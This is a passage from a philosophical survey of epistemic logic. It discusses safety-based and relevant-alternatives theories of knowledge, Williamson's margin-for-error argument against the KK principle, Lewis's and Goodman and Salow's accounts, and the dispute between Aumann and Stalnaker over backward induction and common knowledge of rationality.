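
This looks like Hintikka's clause, but R now depends on which belief we are testing and on what counts as "near" and "the same way". According to *Knowledge Under Threat*, Williamson doesn't intend talk of similar cases to provide a condition we could apply without already understanding knowledge. If so, nearness doesn't remove the circularity in the truth clause.

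### Holliday's results about closure

Holliday's models contain a set of worlds, a relation that determines what the agent believes in each, and an ordering of the worlds by closeness. The agents are perfect logicians who believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so if closure fails, the cause is the theory of knowledge and not a missed inference. For sensitivity, with or without adherence, and for safety without the restriction to the same way, Holliday proves the same result about ordinary propositions. Leaving aside contradictory premises and conclusions that are logical truths:

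> Kp₁ ∧ … ∧ Kpₙ → Kq is valid if and only if q is logically equivalent to the conjunction of one or more of p₁, …, pₙ.

| Principle | Valid? |
|---|---|
| Kp ∧ Kq → K(p ∧ q) | Yes |
| Kp ∧ K(p → q) → K(p ∧ q) | Yes |
| Kp ∧ K(p → q) → Kq | No |
| K(p ∧ q) → Kp | No |
| Kp → K(p ∨ q) | No |
| Kp ∧ Kq → K(p ∨ q) | No |

The failure of K(p ∧ q) → Kp is the most surprising, and Kripke's variation on the barn case illustrates it. Suppose the real barn is red and none of the fakes could have been red. Henry could easily have stopped in front of a white fake and falsely believed it was a barn, so his belief that he is looking at a barn is unsafe. But he could not easily have falsely believed that he was looking at a *red* barn. So he safely believes that it is a red barn without safely believing that it is a barn.

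The same worlds are near for the belief that there is a barn and the belief that there is a red barn. A near world with a white fake counts against only the first belief, because someone who saw the fake would mistake it for a barn but not for a red barn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes the most important advantage of safety as letting us know that radical skeptical hypotheses are false while keeping closure. That is fair for the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, which is true only in distant worlds, but the red barn case shows that safety in its basic form doesn't keep closure in general.

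Nozick welcomed some failures of closure because they seemed to answer the skeptic. We could know that we have hands without knowing that we aren't brains in vats. But the second principle in the table is valid, so someone who knows that they have hands, and that this rules out being a handless brain in a vat, also knows the conjunction "I have hands and I am not a handless brain in a vat". Holliday thinks this principle is about as useful to the skeptic as the one that Nozick rejected. He also points out that nobody has a convincing example of a perfect logician who knows two propositions but not that at least one of them is true, so allowing such a case counts heavily against a theory.

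These theories even allow someone to know "p, and I don't know p", the kind of sentence behind the paradox of knowability. Suppose an agent believes p, correctly thinks that this isn't knowledge, and could easily have believed p falsely. Suppose also that in every near world where p is false, the agent believes they know p. Then they never falsely believe the conjunction in a near world, so they safely believe it. The usual proof that no one can know such a conjunction relies on K(p ∧ q) → Kp, which fails here.

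We could restore closure, at least for propositions the agent believes, by using the same accessibility relation for every belief. On this version, v is accessible from w if v is near w and the agent has all the same beliefs in v, formed in the same ways. But then Henry knows that the red building is a barn, since his beliefs are different in every near world where he is looking at a fake. He knows this only because he noticed the building's color, which, for all he knows, is irrelevant.

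### The margin-for-error argument

Even if a single relation serves for every belief, nearness raises a problem for the KK principle. KK requires accessibility to be transitive, but a world can be near a nearby world without being near the actual world. In Williamson's main example, someone judges the height of a distant tree by eye. Suppose the tree is 20 m tall, worlds differ only in its height, and one world is accessible from another when their heights differ by at most 2 m.

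In the actual world, the accessible heights run from 18 m to 22 m, so the observer knows that the tree is at least 18 m tall. To know that she knows this, she would have to know it in every accessible world. But in the world where the tree is 18 m tall, a height of 16 m is accessible, so she doesn't know there that the tree is at least 18 m tall. The highest lower bound she knows that she knows is 16 m, and each further level of knowledge lowers that bound by another 2 m.

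| What she has | Highest minimum height for which this is true |
|---|---|
| Knowledge (K) | 18 m |
| Knowledge that she knows (KK) | 16 m |
| Knowledge that she knows that she knows (KKK) | 14 m |
| Ten levels of knowledge | 0 m |

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on this model. It uses the margin principle that if she knows that the tree is at least h metres tall, then it is at least h + 2 metres tall. Suppose she has thought about her eyesight and knows this principle.

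1. She knows that the tree is at least 0 m tall.
2. By KK, she knows that she knows this.
3. By closure and the margin principle, she knows that it is at least 2 m tall.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 ten more times, she knows that it is at least 22 m tall.

But the tree is only 20 m tall. Williamson concludes that KK is false, because he would otherwise have to give up closure or deny that she can know about the limits of her eyesight.

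Safety supports the margin principle. If she believed that the tree was at least 19 m tall, it could easily have been 18 m tall while she still believed this, and her belief would then have been false. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that this reasoning fails when the quantity is the same in all close cases. If a tower could not easily have had a different height, then there is no close case in which it is slightly shorter and the observer is wrong about its height, however poor their eyesight.

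Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, tries to show that the argument against KK doesn't depend on the simplicity of the model, because more realistic models have the same problem. In the example, you look from a distance at a clock face with one hand and no marks. Your eyesight is equally good all the way round, and if you can't distinguish two positions, you can't distinguish positions that are closer together either. If you can't distinguish some position from another one a degree away, then each position is indistinguishable from the next all the way round the circle. If accessibility is also transitive, you can't distinguish any position from any other. Transitivity therefore means that you learn either nothing about where the hand is or exactly where it is. Williamson also allows worlds to differ in other ways, such as in how good your eyesight is, and derives the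 same dilemma for worlds that differ only by a rotation.

The puzzle of the surprise examination provides some independent support for rejecting KK. A teacher announces that there will be a surprise exam during the term. The pupils reason that it can't be on the last day, because they would expect it by then. They then rule out the day before in the same way, and so on back to the start of term. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each step requires them to know that the previous step works, so ruling out early days requires many levels of knowledge. If each level is harder to reach than the one before, we can explain why the reasoning is convincing for the last day or two but absurd by the tenth day back.

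### Knowledge under normal conditions

KK is true on some theories of knowledge. Schwarz describes one on which an agent knows p, roughly, when their belief state indicates p. Let s be the proposition that the agent is in that state, let N be the proposition that conditions are normal, and let □ mean "in all worlds".

> s indicates p if and only if □(N → (s → p)) ∧ N.

Suppose that s indicates p. Then □(N → (s → p)) is true at every world, since it is about all worlds. So in any world where conditions are normal and the agent is in s, both halves of the definition are satisfied, and s indicates p. Conditions are in fact normal, so s also indicates that s indicates p. If knowledge is indication, anyone who knows p therefore knows that they know p.

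In the tree example, this means that the same range of heights is accessible from every normal world where the observer is in a given state. Suppose that, under normal conditions, she is in this state only when the tree is between 18 m and 22 m tall. Then she knows that it is at least 18 m tall even if it is exactly 18 m tall. On Williamson's view, she would know this only if the tree were taller than 18 m by some margin. A defender of KK has to reply that if a 17.9 m tree had put her in the same state, conditions would have been abnormal. This reply depends heavily on a very fine distinction between normal and abnormal conditions.

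Daniel Greco and Stalnaker have developed this kind of defense, and Williamson has two further objections to it. One is that what counts as normal varies between worlds and over time. For example, when it had only just become normal for women to vote, it was perhaps not yet normal for this to be normal. If normality doesn't iterate, the proof above fails, because we can't assume that N picks out the same worlds from every world.

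The other objection uses the clock example again. Being in the same state is a transitive relation, so if it also respects the symmetry of the clock, an observer is either in the same state wherever the hand points or in a different state for every position. The defender has to choose the second option, which means that the observer's state carries exact information about the clock. But an observer can be in a state without knowing which state it is, just as your body carries exact information about your blood pressure but you have to measure it to know it.

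Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow defend KK differently. They argue that someone who knows p can base a belief that they know p on that knowledge, and that such a belief is bound to be true. Williamson replies that they evaluate a belief by comparing it with others that have the same basis, and having the same basis is another transitive relation. When someone looks at the clock, we want to compare their belief with what they would have believed if the hand had been one degree away, but not if it had been on the opposite side. No transitive relation that respects the clock's symmetry can do this. Similarity of basis can, but it isn't transitive, so it doesn't support KK.

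### Keeping margins without giving up every higher level

Other philosophers accept that perception has margins but deny that Williamson's deduction refutes KK. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that the deduction treats different forms of knowledge as the same. The margin on what the observer can learn by looking at the tree need not apply to what she works out by thinking about her eyesight. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly argues that a margin principle applies to what someone learns from an inexact observation, not to everything they know afterwards. The observer can therefore use the principle only once after looking at the tree, so the deduction can't reach 22 m.

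This is a good reply to the deduction, but it has a surprising consequence. If she knows by looking that the tree is at least 18 m tall, knows that she knows this, and knows the exact size of her margin, she can deduce with a single use of the principle that the tree is at least 20 m tall. The conclusion is true, but it seems too much to learn from thinking about one's eyesight. The reply also doesn't explain how accessibility could be transitive in the case of the clock.

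Rejecting KK has its own drawback. In the tree model, the observer knows that the tree is at least 18 m tall. She would know that she knows that she knows this only if the tree were at least 24 m tall, and she can rule that out. So she knows "The tree is at least 18 m tall, but I don't know that I know that I know it", which is a very odd thing to assert. Defenders of KK use such examples as evidence, but Goldstein explains them with a weaker principle called Fragility. Under Fragility, if you know p, then for all you know, you know p at every level. You can therefore never know both p and that you lack knowledge of p at some level. You might still lack it without knowing that you do, which KK doesn't allow.

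Fragility fails in the tree model, where nobody has every level of knowledge that the tree is taller than any particular height above zero. Goldstein argues that we can still add Fragility to existing theories that reject KK because of margins for error. In *Knowing to infinity*, Fiat (2025) distinguishes full knowledge, which has every level, from partial knowledge, which doesn't. Fiat reads Goldstein's account of this distinction as requiring the margin principle to be false, and argues that people can have both kinds of knowledge even if it is true. If Fiat is right, margins rule out KK but still allow people to have every level of knowledge about some things.

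Williamson also applies the argument to people's knowledge of their own minds. Suppose someone is freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that they never notice a change from one millisecond to the next. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, safety implies that they still feel cold a millisecond later. So if they always knew when they felt cold, they would still feel cold at noon, when they are actually hot. Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, defends the principle that we know what we believe against arguments of this kind. Many applications of epistemic logic, including models of cooperation, rely on agents having some knowledge of their own minds, and this principle may be enough for some of these applications.

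### What the coin actually did

Suppose a gambler guesses, without looking, that a coin landed heads, and is right. The guess is unsafe, because the coin could easily have landed tails while the gambler made the same guess. But suppose the gambler also believes that the coin *actually* landed heads. "Actually" refers back to our world, as in Edgington's principle, so this belief is still true in a near world where the coin lands tails. The belief is not false in any world, which makes it both safe and sensitive. The gambler therefore knows that the coin actually landed heads, but not that it landed heads.

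Heylen raises this problem in *Counterfactual theories of knowledge and the notion of actuality*. Counting only worlds where the gambler forms the belief in the same way doesn't help, since the belief is true in all worlds. Nozick's adherence condition blocks the result, but his theory shares a further problem with the others. The sentence "The coin landed heads if and only if it actually landed heads" is false of a world where the coin lands tails, even though it sounds trivial. If the gambler believes it in such a world and that world is near, the belief is unsafe and insensitive, so these theories imply that the gambler doesn't know it.

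Heylen solves this by making nearness a relation between pairs of worlds, as in two-dimensional semantics. One world in each pair is the world we suppose to be actual, and the other is the world we are describing. Only pairs of the form (v, v) are near a pair (w, w), so we consider each near world as actual. In a near world where the coin lands tails, it is therefore false that the coin actually landed heads, which makes the gambler's belief unsafe. The trivial sentence is true at every pair (v, v), so the gambler can know it. Heylen proves that this change does not affect which principles are valid for sentences without "actually".

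Counterfactual theories of knowledge therefore need both ways of evaluating a sentence. They select worlds by how easily those worlds might have been actual, then consider them as actual to check what the agent believes about them.

Pairs whose two worlds differ still cause difficulty. We might want to say that, at every pair, people know only truths and also know that the coin landed heads if and only if it actually did. But then that biconditional would be true at every pair, so whatever actually happened would have happened necessarily. Heylen points out that Williamson is committed to the principle that, necessarily, people know only truths, and so has to give up the claim that people have this trivial-sounding knowledge at every pair.

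## Accessibility limited to relevant or normal worlds

A visitor to a zoo looks at a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra". It seems natural to say that she knows it is a zebra, but less natural to say that she knows it isn't a mule painted with stripes, because such a mule would look the same to her. Dretske concluded in *Epistemic Operators* (1970, reprinted in 2016) that a knower has to rule out only the *relevant* alternatives. Stine (1976) adds that the visitor hasn't looked for a paint can or tried paint remover, but that in a reputable zoo she doesn't need to worry that the animal is a disguised mule.

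Dretske defines relevance counterfactually, so that an alternative is relevant only if it might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. If the pen had not held a zebra, it would have been empty or held some other animal, and the visitor can see that neither is the case. Hawke, in *Relevant Alternatives in Epistemology and Logic*, summarizes Dretske's mature view as requiring a reason that the person would not have had if the belief were false. This is close to Nozick's sensitivity condition, and closure fails for the same reason. To test "it isn't a painted mule", we have to consider worlds where it is one, and in those worlds the visitor has the same visual experience. On this view, she therefore knows that it is a zebra but not that it isn't a painted mule, even though being a zebra rules out being a painted mule.

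Keith DeRose objected that this theory allows "abominable conjunctions" to be true, such as "She knows that she has hands, but she doesn't know that she isn't a handless brain in a vat". Nobody talks like this, even in conversations where both halves are true according to the theory.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, starts from a conflict. It sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but hasn't eliminated every possibility of error. Yet if knowledge required eliminating them all, we would know almost nothing, since a hallucination could produce any experience. Lewis's solution is that "every" usually covers a limited range. Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, isn't talking about all the glasses in the world. Lewis's definition has a similar restriction:

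> Someone knows p if and only if p is true in every possibility that their evidence does not eliminate, except those we are properly ignoring.

A possibility is uneliminated if the person's entire perceptual experience and memory are the same in it as they actually are. This is the rule of sameness of information, with experience and memory as the local state. An experience eliminates the possibilities in which the person doesn't have it, whether or not it is accurate. So when Nora hears the recording of a fan in w5, her experience doesn't eliminate w5, even though it misleads her about the fan.

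Lewis considers defining knowledge in terms of the possibilities compatible with what the person knows, but rejects this because it would make the definition trivial. Anyone who accepts closure already agrees that people know what is true in all of those possibilities. The definition then depends on which possibilities we may properly ignore, and Lewis gives rules for deciding this.

| Rule | Effect |
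|---|---|
| Actuality | We may never ignore the possibility that actually obtains for the subject. |
| Belief | We may not ignore a possibility that the subject believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. A lower degree is enough when a mistake would be disastrous. |
| Resemblance | We may not ignore a possibility that saliently resembles one that another rule forbids us to ignore. |
| Attention | If we are attending to a possibility, we aren't ignoring it, so we aren't properly ignoring it. |
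| Reliability | We may usually ignore failures of perception, memory and testimony. |
| Method | We may usually assume that samples are representative and that the best explanation is true. |
| Conservatism | We may usually ignore what people around us ignore, if it is common knowledge that they do. |

The Rule of Actuality solves a problem for the view that knowledge depends only on an agent's information. At w2 we may ignore w5, even though Nora would hear the same sound there, so she knows that the fan is running. At w5 we cannot ignore w5, because it is her actual situation, so she doesn't know. A single model can therefore represent both the case where Nora knows and the case where she is fooled.

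The Rule of Resemblance explains why people in Gettier cases lack knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 4:39, and the time happens to be 4:39. Their belief about the time is true, but we may not ignore the possibility that they looked at 4:22, because it matches actuality with respect to the clock. The rule also explains why people don't know that their lottery tickets will lose, however long the odds. Each ticket's winning saliently resembles every other ticket's winning, and one of these possibilities is actual, so we may not ignore any of them.

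However, every uneliminated possibility resembles actuality with respect to the subject's evidence. If this resemblance counted, we could never ignore an uneliminated possibility, and skepticism would follow. Lewis therefore excludes this resemblance, but he admits that the exception seems ad hoc and that he doesn't know how to reformulate the rule without it.

### How a doubt removes knowledge

Suppose two people are discussing Nora at w2, and one of them suggests that there might be a loudspeaker behind the door. They are no longer ignoring w5, and Nora's evidence doesn't eliminate it. By the Rule of Attention, neither of them can now truly say that she knows the fan is running, although nothing has changed for Nora. Piazza and Dolcini (2020) help explain this by restating the definition in terms of the words "knows that p". Whether these words are true of someone in a conversation depends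 on what the speakers properly ignore.

Philosophers who think that the standards for knowledge vary disagree about whose situation sets them. Lewis thinks the speakers' situation does. For example, detectives can truly say that a suspect knew he was open to blackmail, even if the suspect is a professional skeptic who never ignores any possibility. But if the detectives start to discuss the suspect's doubts, they attend to the same possibilities he does and can no longer truly say that he knew.

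This also lets Lewis keep closure. In some worlds where the zoo visitor has the same experience and memories, the animal is a zebra, and in others it is a painted mule.

| Conversation | Worlds that count | "She knows it's a zebra" | "She knows it isn't a painted mule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is thinking about disguises | Zebra | True | True |
| Somebody has mentioned painted mules | Zebra and painted mule | False | False |

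Closure holds in each row. Dretske takes one verdict from each row when he says that someone can know the animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule. Asking about painted mules involves mentioning them, which moves the conversation from the top row to the bottom one. Lewis thinks that Dretske noticed a real phenomenon but mistook a change of context for a failure of closure.

The drawback appears in the top right cell, where the visitor knows that the animal isn't a painted mule even though she has no evidence against that possibility and the speakers are merely ignoring it. Lewis accepts that such knowledge exists but says that nobody can claim a particular instance of it, since mentioning one would draw attention to the ignored possibility. This resembles the vacuous knowledge that Holliday found in safety theories, except that it disappears when anyone talks about it.

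Many people will also feel that a far-fetched suggestion shouldn't remove knowledge. They could replace "properly ignoring" in the definition with "could properly have ignored". Lewis calls this a standoff. The Rule of Attention is meant to explain why the skeptic's argument seems irresistible while we are listening to it, so someone who finds the argument easy to resist doesn't need the explanation.

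### Knowing that one does not know

Salow shows in *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge* that Lewis's account does not yield the logic S5, although several philosophers, including Williamson, have taken it to. On Lewis's account, a world v is accessible from w if the subject has the same evidence in both and v is in S, the set of worlds that the speakers are not ignoring. Suppose that S contains the four original worlds of Nora's example but not w5. Then the only worlds accessible from w5 are w1 and w2, and the fan is running in both. So at w5 Nora "knows" that the fan is running, although it is off. We do get S5 if we evaluate sentences only at worlds in S, but it is still true that she *could* have known a falsehood.

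Salow corrects this by letting the set of relevant worlds vary with the subject's situation:

> The core of w contains w itself, every world compatible with what the subject believes at w, and every world in S.

> wRv if and only if the subject has the same evidence in w and v, and v saliently resembles some world in the core of w.

Every world resembles itself, so R is reflexive and only truths are known. Suppose w5 doesn't saliently resemble any other world. Then w1 and w2 are accessible from w2, while w1, w2 and w5 are accessible from w5. Nora knows at w2 that the fan is running but doesn't know it at w5. At w5 she also doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because w2 is accessible from w5 and she does know it at w2. Principle 5, that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it, is therefore invalid. The KK principle is also invalid, because resemblance isn't transitive.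 Salow reports hearing from Stalnaker that Lewis at first expected S5 and changed his mind while presenting early versions of the paper.

But Salow also proves that principle 5 survives in a restricted form, if we assume that people always know what they believe:

> If w is in S and Kp is false at w, then K¬Kp is true at w.

1. Suppose that w is in S and Kp is false at w. Then p is false at some v accessible from w.
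2. Let u be any world accessible from w. The subject has the same evidence in u, v and w, and the same beliefs in u as in w.
3. Everything in the core of w is also in the core of u. This holds for w itself, because w is in S. It holds for the other worlds in S, and for the worlds compatible with the subject's beliefs, because these are the same from u as from w.
4. Since v resembles something in the core of w, it resembles something in the core of u. So v is accessible from u, and Kp is false at u.
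5. Since u was any world accessible from w, K¬Kp is true at w.

So people can be unaware of their own ignorance only in worlds that the speakers are ignoring. This looks plainly false. Anyone who describes w5 is attending to it, which puts it in S. Then w5 is accessible from w1, w2 and w5, so the view implies that Nora doesn't know at any of them that the fan is running, and that at w5 she knows that she doesn't know. But at w5 she has no idea that anything is wrong.

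Salow defends Lewis by distinguishing Nora's standard for "know" from that of the people discussing her. Hers is lower because she hasn't considered loudspeakers. If she thought about their standard, she would agree that she doesn't meet it, since she can't detect a loudspeaker by ear. But she doesn't realize that she fails to meet her *own* standard. When the speakers say "She doesn't know that she doesn't know", the embedded "know" is relative to her standard, much as "fun" in "Soraya thinks that roller coasters are fun" means fun for Soraya.

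The defense is ingenious, but its comparison works better for "thinks" than for "knows". People who hate roller coasters can't say "Soraya knows that roller coasters are fun", and Salow concedes that this needs a further explanation. The disputed sentence about Nora has one "know" inside another, so the difficulty affects the very sentence the defense is meant to handle.

Salow's other suggestion is that speakers "ignore" a world when they regard it as abnormal, even if they are talking about it. This lets w5 stay outside S during a conversation about loudspeakers, and the result that people are unaware of their ignorance only in abnormal conditions is unsurprising. But then merely mentioning a doubt no longer removes knowledge, so Lewis's explanation of the skeptic's appeal must be dropped.

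### Normal worlds

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, build a theory on this notion. They have no Rule of Attention, and they replace Lewis's assortment of rules with evidence and comparative normality. In its simplest version:

> wRv if and only if v is compatible with the agent's evidence at w, and w is not sufficiently more normal than v.

If w5, a world with a hidden loudspeaker, is sufficiently less normal than w2, Nora can rule out w5 at w2. At w5, she can rule out neither w5 itself nor the more normal w2. Accessibility is therefore not symmetric, which Goodman and Salow consider an advantage over theories based on closeness.

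They also offer a version for defenders of KK, on which a world compatible with the evidence is accessible from w if it is at least as normal as w, or if no other world compatible with the evidence is sufficiently more normal than it.

*Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) derives normality from probability. In one of its examples, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. An observer knows this and wonders which flip will land heads. Let world n be the one where flip n lands heads. Its probability is (1/2)ⁿ.

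1. A world is more normal the more probable its answer to the observer's question is. So world 1 is the most normal, followed by world 2, and so on.
2. Let τ(n) be the probability that things are no more normal than in world n. This is the probability that the coin takes at least n flips, so τ(n) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. World n is sufficiently more normal than world m if 1 − τ(m)/τ(n) is at least as great as some threshold, here 0.99.
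4. If m is six more than n, τ(m)/τ(n) is 1/64, and the result is about 0.984, which is too low. If m is seven more than n, the ratio is 1/128 and the result is about 0.992. So a world is sufficiently less normal than another if it takes at least seven more flips.

Suppose that the coin will in fact land heads on the first flip. The accessible worlds are then 1 to 7, so before the first flip the observer knows that the coin will land heads within seven flips. Her evidence is compatible with a thousand tails in a row, so this knowledge goes beyond it. If the coin will take longer, she knows less:

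| First heads in fact on | What she knows on the simplest version | What she knows on the KK version |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | Heads within 7 flips | Heads within 7 flips |
| Flip 2 | Heads within 8 flips | Heads within 7 flips |
| Flip 10 | Heads within 16 flips | Heads within 10 flips |

New evidence can also make someone lose a belief without contradicting it. In every row, the observer initially believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips. If she sees tails on the first flip, she believes only that it will land heads within eight. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow argue that the logic of rational belief revision is much weaker than philosophers usually suppose.

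The example conflicts with the plausible principle that someone who knows a coin is fair can't rule out that a flip will land tails unless they can rule out the flip itself. If the coin will land heads on the first flip, world 7 is accessible, so for all the observer knows, there will be a seventh flip. But she knows that the seventh flip won't land tails. If we keep the principle, applying it to each flip in turn implies that she can't even know there will be fewer than a thousand flips.

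In *Coin trials* (2018), Martin Smith defends a version of the principle about justified belief and argues that it need not lead to skepticism about the future. For Smith, an abnormal event is one that would require a special explanation, and a fair coin's landing tails requires none. Goodman and Salow reply with a case in which someone draws a coin from a bag containing one fair coin and one double-headed one, flips it 100 times and sees heads every time. Surely they can now know that it is double-headed. On the probabilistic account they can, since the probability that it is fair is now less than one in 10³⁰. But if the outcomes of fair flips make no difference to normality, they can't, and it is hard to see how scientists could learn a law of nature from repeated observations. This is a strong reply, although Smith maintains in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* that what we can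 justifiably believe about striking runs of coin flips is a puzzle for every theory.

Probability brings back context-dependence, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely the question divides up the possibilities. Suppose that ten people each flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and that each will get heads on the first flip. For each coin, relative to the question of when *that* coin will land heads, an observer knows that it will take at most seven flips. But the probability that all ten coins will land heads within seven flips is (127/128)¹⁰, or about 0.92. This is below the threshold that knowledge requires on this account, so the observer doesn't know the conjunction relative to any question. Closure holds relative to each question, as it does within each of Lewis's contexts, but we can't combine knowledge relative to different questions.

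### Whether "relevant" and "normal" presuppose knowledge

People who disagree about whether Nora knows that the fan is running will probably also disagree about whether the loudspeaker world is relevant, or abnormal enough to dismiss. If we can settle the second question only by first deciding whether she knows, these theories are as circular as Hintikka's truth clause is when we read accessibility as compatibility with knowledge.

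Lewis has a partial answer, since most of the rules rely on notions other than knowledge, such as truth, belief and attention. But he says that the exception to the Rule of Resemblance makes sense given what we use attributions of knowledge for. The rules need this exception to exclude the skeptic's possibilities, so the justification for excluding them depends on a prior view about knowledge.

In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow mostly don't try to define normality independently. They let readers substitute "plausible" for "normal", and they compare their approach to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on an undefined notion of similarity between worlds. Such a theory can still make substantive predictions. In their main example, Bjorn steps on a cheap scale that reads 175.4 pounds. They assume that larger errors in the same direction are never more normal than smaller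 ones, that some errors in each direction are sufficiently less normal than what actually happened, and that perfect accuracy isn't sufficiently more normal than every error. It follows that the weights Bjorn can't rule out form an interval that includes both 175.4 and his true weight.

This also gives the right result in a Gettier case. Suppose he really weighs 165 pounds, well outside the range he believes his weight is in. He has a justified true belief that he weighs either about 175.4 pounds or exactly 165, but he doesn't know it, because he can't rule out the weights in between. Someone who accepts the assumptions about normality learns something about knowledge from them, even without a definition of "normal".

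The probabilistic account seems to explain more, since it uses only evidence and probability, which even skeptics about induction typically accept. But Goodman and Salow treat a person's evidence as part of what that person knows. So the account can explain how the observer gets from knowing that the coin is fair to knowing something about future flips, but not how she knows that the coin is fair.

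The account also depends heavily on the choice of question. Suppose someone holds a losing ticket in a huge lottery. Relative to the question "Will this ticket lose?", they know that it will, because that is true and overwhelmingly probable. Lewis's Rule of Resemblance was meant to exclude exactly this result. Goodman and Salow accept that such cases may be a reason to deny that any context supplies questions of this kind, and they say that explaining how context supplies a question is an urgent problem. If we can choose the right question only by consulting our judgments about what people know, the account is still circular.

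## Knowledge and counterfactual choices in games

Each test of accessibility selects worlds that someone can't rule out. But people deciding what to do also have to think about worlds they have ruled out. A chess player may know that she won't sacrifice her queen, because she would lose if she did. Her reason is about a world where she sacrifices the queen, and that world isn't accessible to her.

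Suppose a chess player knows she won't sacrifice her queen, and her reason is that she would lose if she did. Under the truth clause for K, the material conditional can't express this reason. It makes "if p then q" mean only that p is false or q is true. She doesn't sacrifice her queen at any accessible world, so she knows that if she sacrifices it she loses, but she also knows that if she sacrifices it she wins. Bonanno, in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, quotes Aumann's view that "one really cannot discuss rationality" without counterfactuals. The paper's title states the opposing view, which is more plausible for players who haven't decided yet and so can't rule out either move.

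Aumann's view requires, in addition to R, a selection function f like the one in Huang and Wen's clause for counterfactuals. In Stalnaker's 1968 theory, f(w, p) is the single closest world to w where p is true, and p > q is true at w if q is true at f(w, p). If p is true at w, f(w, p) is w itself. Lewis's 1973 theory is similar but allows several worlds to be equally close. In a model with both R and f, R determines what the chess player knows, and f determines what would happen if she made the move she has rejected.

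### A game with three moves

Two players, A and B, take turns, and each can end the game by stopping. A moves first, then B, then A again.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| A goes on, B stops | 0 | 2 |
| A goes on, B goes on, A stops | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts from the last move:

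1. At the last move, A gets 3 by stopping and 2 by going on, so she would stop.
2. B would therefore get 2 by stopping and 1 by going on, so he would stop.
3. A therefore gets 1 by stopping at once and 0 by going on, so she stops at once.

Both players would have done better if they had both gone on at their first opportunity.

Step 2 is about a move that B never gets to make if the solution is correct. Suppose that A goes on anyway. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, discuss a similar game and give B two possible explanations. Perhaps A doesn't expect B to reason as in step 2, or perhaps she has made a mistake. If she is hoping that B will go on so that she can collect 3, B should stop. But if she has made a mistake, she may make another. Let q be the probability B now gives to A's going on at the last move. Stopping gives him 2, and going on gives him on average:

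> 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

This is more than 2 if q is above 1/3, and then B should go on.

Suppose B initially gave a probability of 98% to A stopping at once, 1% to her going on in order to collect 3, and 1% to her going on at every opportunity. When she goes on, only the last two possibilities are left, and they are equally likely, so q is 1/2 and B should go on. If he had instead divided the 2% into 1.6% and 0.4%, q would be 0.2 and he should stop. His confidence in A's rationality was the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine what he should do.

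If A thinks the chance that B will go on is more than 1/3, she expects to get more than 1 by going on herself, because she can collect 3 if B does. Going on would then not be a mistake, so B would have a reason to expect her to stop at the last move.

### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's reply

Dekel and Gul's survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists several apparently contradictory conclusions about such games. Some theorists hold that common knowledge of rationality is problematic or inconsistent in them, and others that the standard models are incomplete. Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that if the players have common knowledge of rationality, they reach the backward induction outcome.

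Aumann's models, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out, give each player a partition and give each world a strategy for each player. A strategy is a plan that specifies a move for every point where the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Players know their own plans. In Pacuit and Roy's version, a player is rational at a point unless they know that some other plan would earn them more from there on. For the three-move game, the proof runs as follows:

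1. A knows her own plan for the last move. If she is rational there, her plan is to stop.
2. B knows that A is rational, so he knows that this is her plan. If he is rational, his plan is to stop.
3. A knows that B is rational and knows this about her, so she knows that he would stop. She therefore stops at once.

Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, proved Aumann's theorem in the proof checker Coq, so its correctness isn't in doubt.

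Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* reports that at a round table in 1998, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution. Stalnaker then stated a seemingly contradictory theorem, that it does not. Players are substantively rational if they are rational at every point where they might have to move. Both theorems are correct, although Aumann and Stalnaker were apparently using the same definitions.

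Pacuit and Roy explain Stalnaker's theorem with a different game. A can stop for payoffs of (2, 2), then B can stop for (1, 1), then A can stop for (0, 0), and if nobody stops, each gets 3. By backward induction, both players should go on at every move. Suppose it is common knowledge that A will stop at her first move, that B would stop if he got to move, and that A would go on at the last move. By Aumann's standard B is irrational, because he knows that going on would get him 3. Stalnaker instead considers what B would know if A had gone on. In the closest world where she does, B can't rule out that she would stop at the last move and leave him with 0, so it is rational for him to stop and take 1. Since A knows that B would stop, it is rational for her to stop first and take 2. Rationality is therefore common knowledge, but each player gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get by backward induction.

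### What a player would believe after a surprise

In 2001 Halpern traced the disagreement to the statement that if a player got to move, the player would be rational. Aumann reads it as a material conditional and Stalnaker as a counterfactual. Pacuit and Roy set out Halpern's analysis using a selection function f(w, v), which picks the closest world to w where play reaches the point v. Besides the usual conditions on a selection function, there are two about what stays the same when we move from w to f(w, v):

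- F3: The players' plans from v onwards are the same in f(w, v) as in w.
- F4: If a player in f(w, v) can't rule out some combination of plans from v onwards, the player couldn't rule it out in w either.

Stalnaker's example satisfies F3 but not F4. Halpern proved that when both hold, common knowledge of rationality implies the backward solution even on Stalnaker's reading. Aumann's theorem is a special case in which the converse of F4 also holds, so players do not change their views about later moves after a surprise.

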